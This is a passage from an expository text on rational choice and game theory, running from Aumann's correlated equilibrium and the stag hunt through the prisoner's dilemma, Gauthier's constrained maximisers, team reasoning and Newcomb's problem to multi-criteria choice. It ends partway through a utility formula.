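The theorem in Aumann's 1987 paper is the closest anyone has come to deriving an equilibrium from maximising alone. Aumann assumed that players have a common prior and that it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility given her information, but not that they know one another's beliefs or choices. He proved that the probabilities of their combinations of choices then form a correlated equilibrium.

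Suppose a device draws one combination of choices at random, with odds that everyone knows, and tells each player only her own part. The odds are a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying the device while the others obey. For example, both hunters might hunt stag when the sky is clear and hare when it is cloudy. If clear and cloudy mornings are equally common, each hunter's average payoff is 3.5, and neither has a reason to depart from the pattern.

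Let *a* be the probability that both hunt stag, *b* that only Rosa does, *c* that only Tom does, and *d* that both hunt hare. When the device tells Rosa to hunt stag, stag must be at least as good for her as hare, so 4*a* ≥ 3(*a* + *b*), which means *a* ≥ 3*b*. When it tells her to hunt hare, 3(*c* + *d*) ≥ 4*c*, which means 3*d* ≥ *c*. Tom's conditions are the same with *b* and *c* exchanged:

*a* ≥ 3*b*, *a* ≥ 3*c*, 3*d* ≥ *b*, 3*d* ≥ *c*.

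The proof of Aumann's theorem uses similar reasoning. Rosa's choice is best for her given whatever information she has. Stag is therefore the best choice in every situation in which she hunts it, so it is also the best choice on average across those situations, which is the condition *a* ≥ 3*b*.

The conditions limit how often the hunters can fail to coordinate. If *b* and *c* both equal *m*, then *a* must be at least 3*m* and *d* at least *m*/3. The four probabilities add up to 1, so *m* is at most 3/16, and one hunter waits alone for a stag at most 3/8 of the time. The mixed equilibrium reaches that limit. Without a common prior there is no limit, since Rosa may be certain that both will hunt stag while Tom is certain that both will hunt hare.

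In some games a correlated equilibrium is better for both players than any fair compromise between Nash equilibria. Aumann used the game of chicken, in which two players each get 6 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a device picks, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or stand firm, and so expects 4 from giving way and 3.5 from standing firm. A player told to stand firm knows that the other will give way, and prefers 7 to 6. Each player averages 5, compared with 4.5 if they tossed a coin to decide who gives way.

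All this depends on the assumption of a common prior. In Savage's theory each person has her own probabilities and utilities, and his axioms do not require two people to agree. Aumann defended the assumption by pointing out that estimates, unlike tastes, can be biased or unbiased, and that people criticise one another for wishful thinking. He argued that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

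Aumann also showed that, without the assumption, both players in one zero-sum game can expect to win 3 on average, even though they are rational and their rationality is common knowledge. At least one of them is badly wrong about what will happen. Aumann thought that an analysis that allowed such results would hide the conflict of interests that game theory is meant to study.

That is a good reason for a theorist to want the assumption, but a weaker reason to think rational people must satisfy it. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that Aumann's defence is purely formal. Savage kept a person's own choices out of the states to which she gives probabilities, while Aumann's states include everyone's choices. The common prior would therefore have to include the probability that Rosa gave to her own choice to hunt stag before she had any information,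 and it is hard to say what that probability would mean. Hédoin suggests reinterpreting the assumption as a claim that the players reason alike. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of this literature, also raises concerns about the common prior, and concludes that attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know are unsatisfactory.

Even if Rosa and Tom do have a common prior, the theorem does not determine what they should hunt, because it is a correlated equilibrium for both always to hunt stag and also for both always to hunt hare.

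### Picking one equilibrium

Harsanyi had told Kadane and Larkey that a theory of rational play should guide players' expectations. In 1988 he and Reinhard Selten published a theory meant to select a single equilibrium in every game. If rational players all knew the theory, each would know what to expect of the others, and maximising expected utility would again determine which act each should choose.

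Two of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria for choosing between equilibria conflict in the stag hunt. Each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 from hunting hare, and 0 from hunting stag alone. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, so payoff dominance selects stag. Risk dominance compares how much the players would lose if they were wrong about which equilibrium they were in. A hunter who abandons the stag equilibrium alone loses 1, while one who abandons the hare equilibrium alone loses 3. Harsanyi and Selten multiplied the two players' losses, which gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so risk dominance selects hare. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is also the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Here, that player expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

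The 1988 theory gave priority to payoff dominance, so the hunters should hunt stag. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, gave priority to risk dominance instead, so they should hunt hare. He proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimating a theoretical probability for each equilibrium from these measures, and taking the most probable equilibrium as the solution.

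Harsanyi reversed the order of the criteria between 1988 and 1995, although Rosa and Tom's utilities, information and ability to reason had not changed, so the choice between the criteria can hardly follow from the meaning of "rational". The argument for stag is that both hunters can see that they would be better off if they both hunted it. But Rosa's reason for hunting stag is only as good as her confidence that Tom will hunt it too, and his interest in the stag does not show that he is confident in her. The same gap remains in the Hi-Lo game, even though nobody doubts which equilibrium people should choose.

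Another approach drops the assumption that everything about the game is common knowledge. In *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) studied how a little uncertainty can rule out all but one equilibrium. They call an equilibrium *p*-dominant if each player's action in it is a best reply whenever she believes the others will play theirs with probability at least *p*. The hare equilibrium is *p*-dominant for any *p* of at least 1/4, while the stag equilibrium is *p*-dominant only if *p* is at least 3/4.

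Suppose that on some mornings Tom has a bad leg and has to hunt hare. If Rosa thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance of this, she hunts hare too. On other mornings Tom's leg is fine, but he hunts hare because he thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that Rosa will do so out of worry about his leg. Rosa has to allow for those mornings too. Depending on what each can observe, the worry may spread until both hunt hare even on mornings when both know that Tom is well. Hunting hare spreads more easily than hunting stag because a player needs less suspicion that the other will do it for it to be the best choice.

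Neither approach describes behaviour reliably. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment with a game in which payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium, unlike in the stag hunt. Only half of the subjects chose that equilibrium's strategy.

### A guessing game

Common knowledge of rationality rules out neither choice in the stag hunt, so it is hard to test there. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel studied a game in which the assumption has a definite consequence. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a given fraction of the average wins.

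Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. The average cannot be more than 100, so the target cannot be more than 66⅔, and a higher guess can never do better than 66⅔. If everybody sees this, the average will be at most 66⅔ and the target at most 44.4. If everybody knows that everybody sees it, the target will be at most 29.6. Each further step requires another layer of knowledge about other people's rationality, and if the layers continue without end, only 0 is left. Everybody guessing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium.

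People rarely guess 0 when they first play, but they may still be maximising expected utility. Someone who expects the others to guess at random will expect an average of 50 and should guess about 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason like that should guess about 22. If the average is in fact 33, the person who guesses 22 beats a game theorist who guesses 0. The evidence counts against the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, and it supports Kadane and Larkey's advice to find out how people actually play.

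Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, trace level-*k* models, which describe this kind of reasoning, to Nagel's paper. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and theorists usually assume that it chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

In the stag hunt, a level-1 player assumes the other player is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and therefore hunts hare, as do players at every higher level. But if level-0 players hunted stag four times out of five, everyone above them would hunt stag. The prediction depends on an assumption about level-0 players, who don't reason about others, and that assumption can't be derived from rationality.

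A guess above 0 could mean that the player doubts the others, or that she has not worked out the game herself. Experimenters later tried to separate these explanations by comparing groups of different sizes. With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 is the best guess whatever the other player does, and doubting the other player is no reason to guess higher. The experimenters found that when people played repeatedly, their guesses moved towards 0 mainly because they saw what the other player had chosen and adapted to it, and not generally because they had worked out the game themselves.

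## Games in which individual maximising serves the players badly

When Rosa hunts stag and Tom hunts hare, she goes hungry because she wrongly expected him to hunt stag too. In other games, two players can maximise expected utility, predict each other correctly, and still both end up worse off than two people who ignored the definition. Critics have concluded that the definition is self-defeating. As Sugden summarises the charge, rationality is supposed to mean choosing efficient means to one's ends, yet in some situations a person who follows the theory achieves less than one who doesn't.

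### The dominance argument

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates with two caps. Rose has a red cap and Bill has a blue one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each decides whether to give their cap away or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets a utility of 1 from their own cap, 2 from the other's, 3 from both and 0 from neither. The first figure in each cell is Rose's utility and the second is Bill's.

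| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rose gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rose keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill gives his cap away, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it. If he keeps his, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by giving it. Keeping is better for her in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates giving. The same is true for Bill. Two maximisers therefore keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by swapping.

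This argument makes very few assumptions. Rose doesn't need to know what Bill wants, whether he is rational, or how likely he is to swap. Only the order of her own four utilities matters, so changing the numbers makes no difference if the order stays the same. The outcome in which both keep is also the only Nash equilibrium, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria as the hunters did. Talking doesn't help them either, because Bill does better by keeping his cap even if he has promised to swap it, whereas Tom has good reason to hunt stag once he has agreed to.

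Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor at Princeton, introduced the story of the prisoners in a talk to psychologists at Stanford in 1950. In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Howard Raiffa, who studied the same game at about that time, thought that economists "probably knew for a long time before 1950" that dominant strategies could leave everyone worse off.

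### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in January 1950 to test whether people would reach a Nash equilibrium when it paid them badly. Their players were Armen Alchian, the economist who wrote about the survival of firms, and the mathematician John Williams. They played 100 rounds for the following amounts in cents, with Alchian's listed first.

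| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian and Williams played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Insko's *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)* reports that one player cooperated 68 times and the other 78, and that both defected in only 14 rounds, so both cooperated in 60. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) gives their earnings as 40 cents for Alchian and 65 for Williams. Both did better than if they had defected in every round, as equilibrium requires, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Steady cooperation would have earned them more, 50 cents and a dollar.

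Each man kept a log of comments. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* recounts that the first player, Alchian, initially expected both to defect, while Williams saw the value of cooperating. In an anecdote reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams also cooperated first and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. Even after he began cooperating, Alchian defected regularly, unhappy that Williams was earning more, and Williams punished him by defecting in the next round. "The stinker," Williams wrote after one defection. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, but Alchian defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

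Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference explained it better. Nash disagreed, and Flood printed his comment in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash argued that Alchian and Williams had played one long game rather than 100 short ones. A strategy for the long game is a complete plan, including how to respond to whatever the other player has done.

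Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect then. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, both should defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Nash called this the "Hangman's Paradox" and thought nobody could reason it through over 100 rounds.

He also described a pair of strategies that is nearly an equilibrium, in which each man cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. The best reply to this strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which would gain Alchian only half a cent and Williams one cent over full cooperation. If the number of rounds is uncertain, the strategies can form an exact equilibrium. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another. Alchian can expect ½/(1 − *d*) cents from continued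 cooperation, but only 1 cent if he defects now and gets nothing afterwards, so he should cooperate if *d* is at least 1/2. Williams has more to gain from defecting, and should cooperate if *d* is at least 2/3.

Nash was struck by how inefficiently the two men had collected their rewards, and added, "One would have thought them more rational." The remark is odd because, by his own account, the only exactly rational play would have earned them less. He seems to have used "rational" to mean good at getting what one wants, and the charge that individual maximising defeats itself depends on that sense of the word.

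The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a game that people play only once. Nash suggested rotating the players and not telling them what others had chosen until the end. In a later experiment, *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs could change their choices at any moment during a 60-second game, and in most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. Dividing the minute into eight rounds produced less than half as much cooperation, and in single games cooperation fell almost to zero. Cooperating may be the best way to maximise when people can respond to one another, so the argument that maximising is self-defeating is strongest when they cannot.

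### Reasoning backwards from the end

Sugden doubts that arguing backwards from the last move is sound, even for ideally rational players. He uses a short version of the centipede game, in which Dora and Eli take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Whoever continues pays £1, and the bank then gives the other player £10.

| How the game ends | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Dora stops at once | 0 | 0 |
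| Dora continues, Eli stops | −1 | 10 |
| Both continue, then Dora stops | 9 | 9 |
| Both continue, then Dora continues again | 8 | 19 |

Dora would stop at her second turn, because she would get £9 by stopping and £8 by continuing. Eli can foresee that, so he would stop at his turn and take £10 rather than £9. Dora can foresee that too, so she stops at once, and both get nothing when they could have had £9 each.

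But whether stopping at once maximises Dora's expected utility depends on what Eli would do if she continued. If rationality is common knowledge and a rational player always stops, Eli knows that she cannot continue. If she did, he might decide that she is irrational. If he then thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would continue again, continuing would be better for him than taking £10. Dora would end up with £9, so she would have been right to continue. Sugden concludes that in some games common knowledge of rationality is not a coherent assumption. If he is right, Dora and Eli's poor result doesn't count against maximising. The same defence doesn't work for the single prisoner's dilemma, because Rose's argument for keeping her cap assumed nothing about Bill's rationality.

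### What the usual reply concedes

Most decision theorists answer that Rose's choice can be rational even though both people do badly when both make it. She controls only her own cap, and she does better by keeping it whatever her partner does. She gets 3 rather than 2 if her partner gives, and 1 rather than 0 if her partner keeps. Two givers do better than two keepers, but that comparison changes the partner's choice as well as hers. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called theories of this kind collectively self-defeating. He did not think this a decisive objection to a theory of individual rationality, because such a theory was not meant as a code for groups.

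This reply is correct about the prisoner's dilemma, but a defender of the definition can then promise only that maximising gets Rose the best result available given what Bill does. She may still be worse off when everyone maximises than she would be if no one did.

Some theorists go further and deny that the question can arise. On their view, utilities only represent what Rose would choose in this game itself, so if she would give her cap away, the table is wrong and she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid settling the matter by definition, Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, takes the utilities from choices that involve nobody else. The 3, 2, 1 and 0 then give Rose's ranking of the four results if she could simply pick one, which leaves open whether she should give her cap away when Bill is also choosing.

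### The toxin puzzle

The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, creates a problem for a single player. A billionaire offers a person $1 million if, at midnight on Monday, she intends to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A panel of psychologists, who are almost never wrong, judges whether she has the intention. If they decide that she does, she gets the money at once and keeps it whether or not she drinks.

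Sugden imagines two people who are offered a million if, on Monday, they intend to drink something on Tuesday that will make them ill. Rachael maximises utility. She knows on Monday that she won't drink, because by Tuesday the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She therefore cannot intend to drink, and she gets nothing. Irene believes that having intended to do something is a reason to do it, so she can form the intention. She collects the million and drinks. When Rachael tells her that drinking is irrational, Irene replies that Rachael is the poorer of the two.

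The usual reply to the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help here, because no other player's choice explains why Irene does better. Parfit answered that a theory can be self-effacing without being self-defeating. Under Rachael's theory, she should become someone like Irene if she can, even if that means believing something false about what it is rational to do on Tuesday. If she tries and fails, she has still done all she can to get what she wants, so nobody can call her irrational.

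Edward McClennen drew the opposite conclusion. He judged a method of choosing by how well it serves the person who uses it, and recommended "resolute choice", which means making the best plan and carrying it out without reconsidering unless something unforeseen happens. Sugden replies that Rachael cannot adopt this method for McClennen's reason. If all she wants is the best result, she will have reason on Tuesday to leave the toxin alone, and she can foresee this on Monday. Irene succeeds because her resolution does not depend on whether it benefits her.

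One could instead attribute an unusual preference to Irene, but it would be for "being ill because I kept a resolution", not for nausea itself. That result cannot be separated from the choice she faced, and Savage's theory does not allow such results, as the case of the disappointed owner of ticket 1 in Allais's problem showed.

Ordinary exchanges can have the same structure as this far-fetched puzzle. Thomas Hobbes discussed two people who would both gain if the first did the second a service now and the second returned it later. The first should go ahead only if she expects a return, but once she has done her part, the second has no further reason to do his. He would therefore gain from being able to give her a binding assurance, even though honouring it would leave him worse off than breaking it.

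### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on cases of this kind. In "Reason and Maximization" (1975) he argued that a person who tries to maximise utility should also ask which conception of rationality it would be best to have, and that the answer is not ordinary maximising. He developed the alternative in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier believed he had justified voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone.

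Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the best reply to what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if its benefits are reasonably fair and she expects enough cooperation to do better than if nobody cooperated. Otherwise she behaves like a straightforward maximiser. She will therefore swap caps with someone she takes to be like herself, but keep her cap when she recognises a cheat.

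Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximisers swap and get 2 each. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from every meeting, because nobody trusts her. People choosing a disposition only for the utility it will bring them should therefore choose constraint. Now suppose that dispositions are invisible. If a constrained maximiser expects enough cooperation to hand over her cap, a straightforward maximiser can take it and keep his own, so constraint is no longer the better choice.

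Gauthier thought that real people are in between, or "translucent": others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and swap, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. When both people keep their caps, each gets 1. A constrained maximiser gains 1 more from a swap and loses 1 when someone fools her, while a straightforward maximiser gains 2 by fooling someone. With the caps' utilities, the averages are

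constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*

Constraint is better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. The table gives three examples.

| Constrained share (*r*) | Recognition (*p*) | Deception (*q*) | Constrained average | Straightforward average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

If half the population is constrained, constrained players must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must be above 11, because most of the people they meet are potential cheats. Even if almost everyone is constrained, the ratio must be above 2.

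The formula treats *r* as fixed, much as Crusoe treats the frequency of storms. But if other people also choose their dispositions rationally, *r* depends on their choices, which is the difficulty von Neumann and Morgenstern raised in 1944. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning can apply only to one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and that two rational actors who face each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

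Another difficulty is the last step of Gauthier's argument, his claim that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to perform the acts that express it. Suppose Rose has become a constrained maximiser and recognises Bill as another. He is about to hand over his cap. If she keeps hers, she gets 3 instead of 2, and her past choice of disposition does not alter these figures. The argument shows that she would do well to be the sort of person who gives, but it doesn't obviously show that giving is rational for her, any more than the million offered for intending to drink the toxin shows that it is rational to drink it.

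Threats show more clearly the gap between having a rational disposition and acting rationally. A firm with a monopoly may profit from being disposed to start a ruinous price war against any newcomer, because the disposition will usually keep newcomers out. If one enters anyway, the war would harm both firms and gain nothing, and it is hard to believe that starting it is rational just because it was rational to adopt the disposition. In 1994 Gauthier narrowed his claim to exclude such cases, holding that acting on an intention is rational only if it leaves a person no worse off than if she had never formed it. Irene passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, while the monopolist whose threat has failed does not. The new rule gives more plausible answers, but it compares Irene's act with a life that is no longer open to her, since by Tuesday she will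 be rich whether or not she makes herself ill.

In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea that cooperation is maximising under a constraint. He now held that people who cooperate rationally aim directly for a Pareto-undominated result, one in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This replaced his argument that maximisers have reason to restrain themselves with a different account of rationality.

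### Why High?

In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose between High and Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Neither player is tempted to cheat, and almost everyone sees at once that both should choose High.

This is surprisingly hard to derive from maximising. A player's best reply is High if they think the other player has more than a 1/11 chance of choosing High, and Low if they think the chance is smaller. Both choosing Low is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality rules out neither choice, as in the stag hunt.

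Sugden illustrates the problem with two footballers. One has the ball and can pass left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet it, with no time to signal. If both go left, the chance of a goal is 10%. If both go right, it is 11%, and otherwise it is zero. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. The first player replies that right is a good move for him only if his teammate goes right too. The coach points out that the teammate is in the room and has heard the same advice. The player answers that his teammate has been given no better reason to go right than he has.

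The philosopher David Hodgson described this kind of game in 1967 as a problem for act-utilitarians, people who always do whatever they expect to produce the most good overall. Two such people want the same thing, so selfishness is not the cause of the problem. Gauthier tried to solve it in 1975 by adding a rule, the Principle of Coordination, which requires each player to do their part in any equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others. Sugden agrees that the rule is consistent with maximising but denies that maximising implies it. Each player has reason to obey the rule only if they expect the other to obey it, and the rule does not justify that expectation. Harsanyi and Selten's criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, have the same limitation. Both select High, but neither explains why an individual maximiser should expect the other player to use it.

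### Asking what we should do

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach proposed that people in this position reason as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" She compares the four combinations of choices, finds that both choosing High is best for the two of them, and does her part. She doesn't need to predict the other player's choice and find the best reply to it. On this account, the coach's advice makes sense because he is advising the pair, just as a book on bridge advises partners who must bid and play separately.

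Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when people reason as a team. Bacharach holds that features of the situation, such as a shared interest, can set off a psychological process that leads a person to think as part of a group. She then works out what would be best for the group, allowing for the chance that some members are not thinking this way. Sugden puts more weight on assurance, arguing that a person has reason to follow the team's plan if she can be confident that the others will too. He also holds that the plan should benefit every member rather than maximise a single utility function for the group.

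A critic can ask why an individual should care what is best for "us". Sugden replied in his 1991 survey that this demand may be mistaken, because it assumes that every recommendation must be addressed to an individual. The failure to justify High suggests that some should be addressed to people jointly. If so, the definition needs a larger change than an extra rule about beliefs, because it is about what each individual should do rather than what people should do together. An individual utility function can rank the two men's results without determining what either should do.

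By the same reasoning, Rose and Bill should swap caps. Sugden admits that this threatens to subvert game theory, and he regards Gauthier's constrained maximisation as a version of team reasoning. But in Hi-Lo, team reasoning fills a gap, because individual reasoning gives no definite answer. In the cap game, it contradicts the answer Rose reaches by reasoning individually. One can therefore accept team reasoning in Hi-Lo and still think that Rose would be foolish to give up her cap.

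### Teams or levels

Level-*k* models explain the choice of High without teams. A level-1 player assumes that the other chooses at random, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 0.5, so she chooses High, as does everyone at a higher level. As in the stag hunt, this explanation relies on an assumption about people who don't reason about others, but it predicts the right behaviour. We cannot tell which account is correct just by observing that people choose High.

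Individual maximising can serve players badly in pure coordination games, in which they want to match and do not care how. In Gauthier's example, set in 1910, a woman has told a friend that her train from Leicester reaches London at 12.05, and both then realise that two trains arrive at that time, one at St Pancras and one at Marylebone. Meeting at either station is worth 5 to each of them. If they go by utilities alone, they have no reason to prefer one station and will meet half the time. But both know that the line to St Pancras carries more passengers, so that station stands out. Gauthier suggested that they should redescribe their options as seeking the station that stands out or ignoring what stands out. If both seek it, each gets 5, and otherwise each can expect only 2.5. Sugden considers this a roundabout way to reach Thomas Schelling's conclusion that people in such games look for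 any clue they can share and are rational to use it.

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested the two explanations in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). They asked some people to pick any item from a list, others to guess what a picker had chosen, and others to try to match a partner. If the list contained three seaside resorts and one inland industrial town, the two explanations could predict different choices. People who reason in levels start from what someone would pick without thinking, so those trying to match should choose a popular resort. Team reasoners look for a rule that would work if both partners used it, and may choose the town because it is the only one of its kind, even though few people would pick it for its own sake.

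One of the two experiments by Bardsley and his colleagues strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported the explanation by levels of reasoning. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context. People therefore use team reasoning at least some of the time, but it cannot be a general description of how they coordinate.

### Newcomb's problem

A puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that "maximise expected utility" can mean two different rules, even once a person has her probabilities.

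A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast her choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. Utility here is the number of dollars she receives.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
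|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose she treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes the closed box alone, it has a 99% chance of holding the million, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she takes both, that chance is only 1% and her expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so she should take the closed box alone.

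But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and she cannot change that now. Let *m* be her probability that the million is there. The closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*m*, and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *m* is. The same dominance argument favoured Rose's keeping her cap.

The two calculations use different probabilities. For an act *a* and states *s*, they are

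evidential: the sum of *P*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

causal: the sum of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where the act has no influence on which state holds.

*P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Richard Jeffrey used the evidential formula in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), while Savage's theory, with a suitable list of states, gives the causal one. The two formulas agree for Crusoe because his choice of whether to fish is no evidence about the weather. They can give different results when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

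People who take only the closed box point out that they leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. David Lewis answered in 1981 that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality, so irrational people end up richer. Someone who took both boxes and got $1,000 could not have got the million, because the closed box was already empty. A friend who could see into the closed box would always advise taking both, whatever the friend saw.

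The case against the evidential rule is clearest in medical examples. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. A person who would enjoy a cigarette seems to have no reason to refuse, but refusing would be good news about her genes, so the evidential rule appears to recommend refusing. Its defenders reply that she can already feel the desire, and once she takes that into account, she learns nothing more about the gene from smoking. This defence may not extend to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor could be just as accurate about people who notice their own inclinations.

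The causal rule has its own difficulty when the opponent can predict the player's choice. If Moriarty can forecast Holmes's choices almost perfectly, Holmes should expect to meet him wherever he decides to go. Once Holmes leans towards Dover, he should prefer Canterbury, and once he leans towards Canterbury, he should prefer Dover. Choosing at random helps him only if Moriarty cannot predict the result. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a similar case in 1978, about a man trying to avoid Death.

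In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one. Sugden considers the problem more fantastic than the toxin puzzle and less obviously connected to economics, but Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem, because another person who reasons much as you do can take the place of the predictor.

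Suppose Rose thinks there is a 90% chance that Bill will make the same choice as she does. Under the evidential rule, giving her cap away is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her and keeping it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so she should give it away. With these utilities, giving is better whenever she thinks the chance of a match is above 75%. Under the causal rule, she should keep her cap however alike they are, because her choice has no effect on his. If she finds out what Bill has done before she chooses, her choice is no longer evidence about his, and she should keep her cap under both rules.

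## Conflicting aims within one agent

Rose could rank every way of swapping caps, and her difficulty came from Bill. A person can also be unable to maximise when nobody else is involved, because she has several aims and no set rate for trading one against another. Suppose Helen has job offers from a bank, a library and a school. She scores each job out of ten for pay and free time, the two things she cares about. The bank gets 10 for pay and 0 for free time, the library gets 0 and 10, and the school gets 4 and 4.

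An option is Pareto-undominated if no available option is better in one respect without being worse in another. All three jobs are undominated. A café job that scored 4 for pay and 2 for free time would be dominated, because the school pays as much and leaves more free time. Helen can reject the café without deciding how much an hour of free time is worth. She can't choose among the other three jobs from her scores alone, because any move between them gains on one aim and loses on the other.

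### Adding and multiplying

Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that a weighted average would turn two aims into one. If Helen gives pay a weight of *w* and free time a weight of 1 − *w*, the bank scores 10*w*, the library 10(1 − *w*) and the school 4. Whatever *w* is, the bank or the library scores at least 5, so the school never comes first. On a chart of the two scores, the school lies below the straight line from the bank to the library, and an option below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. A school that scored 6 on both aims would lie above the line and come first for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

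Other formulas do pick the school.

| | Pay | Free time | Average | Sum of square roots | Product | Product after adding 10 to each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.16 | 0 | 200 |
| Library | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.16 | 0 | 200 |
| School | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 196 |

Multiplying the scores favours the school because a zero on one aim makes the product zero, however high the other score is. But this result depends on where the scale starts. If Helen scored jobs from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, the school would lose. Such a shift doesn't change which option has the highest weighted sum, but changing the spacing between scores can. Taking the square roots of the scores before adding them is enough to make the school win.

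The jobs' order on each aim stays the same throughout the table, and only the formula changes. Neither the two orders nor the instruction to maximise justifies choosing one formula over another. Helen has to supply the reason herself, for instance that a job that leaves no free time is unbearable however well it pays.

### Questioning the chooser

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out how to get such a formula from the person who has to choose. In their method, described in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), an analyst breaks vague aims down into measurable ones, checks how the person's preferences on one measure depend on the others, and then asks about gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for a single aim. Among other cases, they applied it to a new airport for Mexico City, using six measures that included cost, travel time, safety and noise.

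Suppose Helen finds a score of 4 for pay exactly as good as a 40% chance of 10 and otherwise 0, however much free time she has, and that the same is true of free time whatever her pay. If *x* and *y* are her scores divided by ten, her utility must then have the form

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*xy*,

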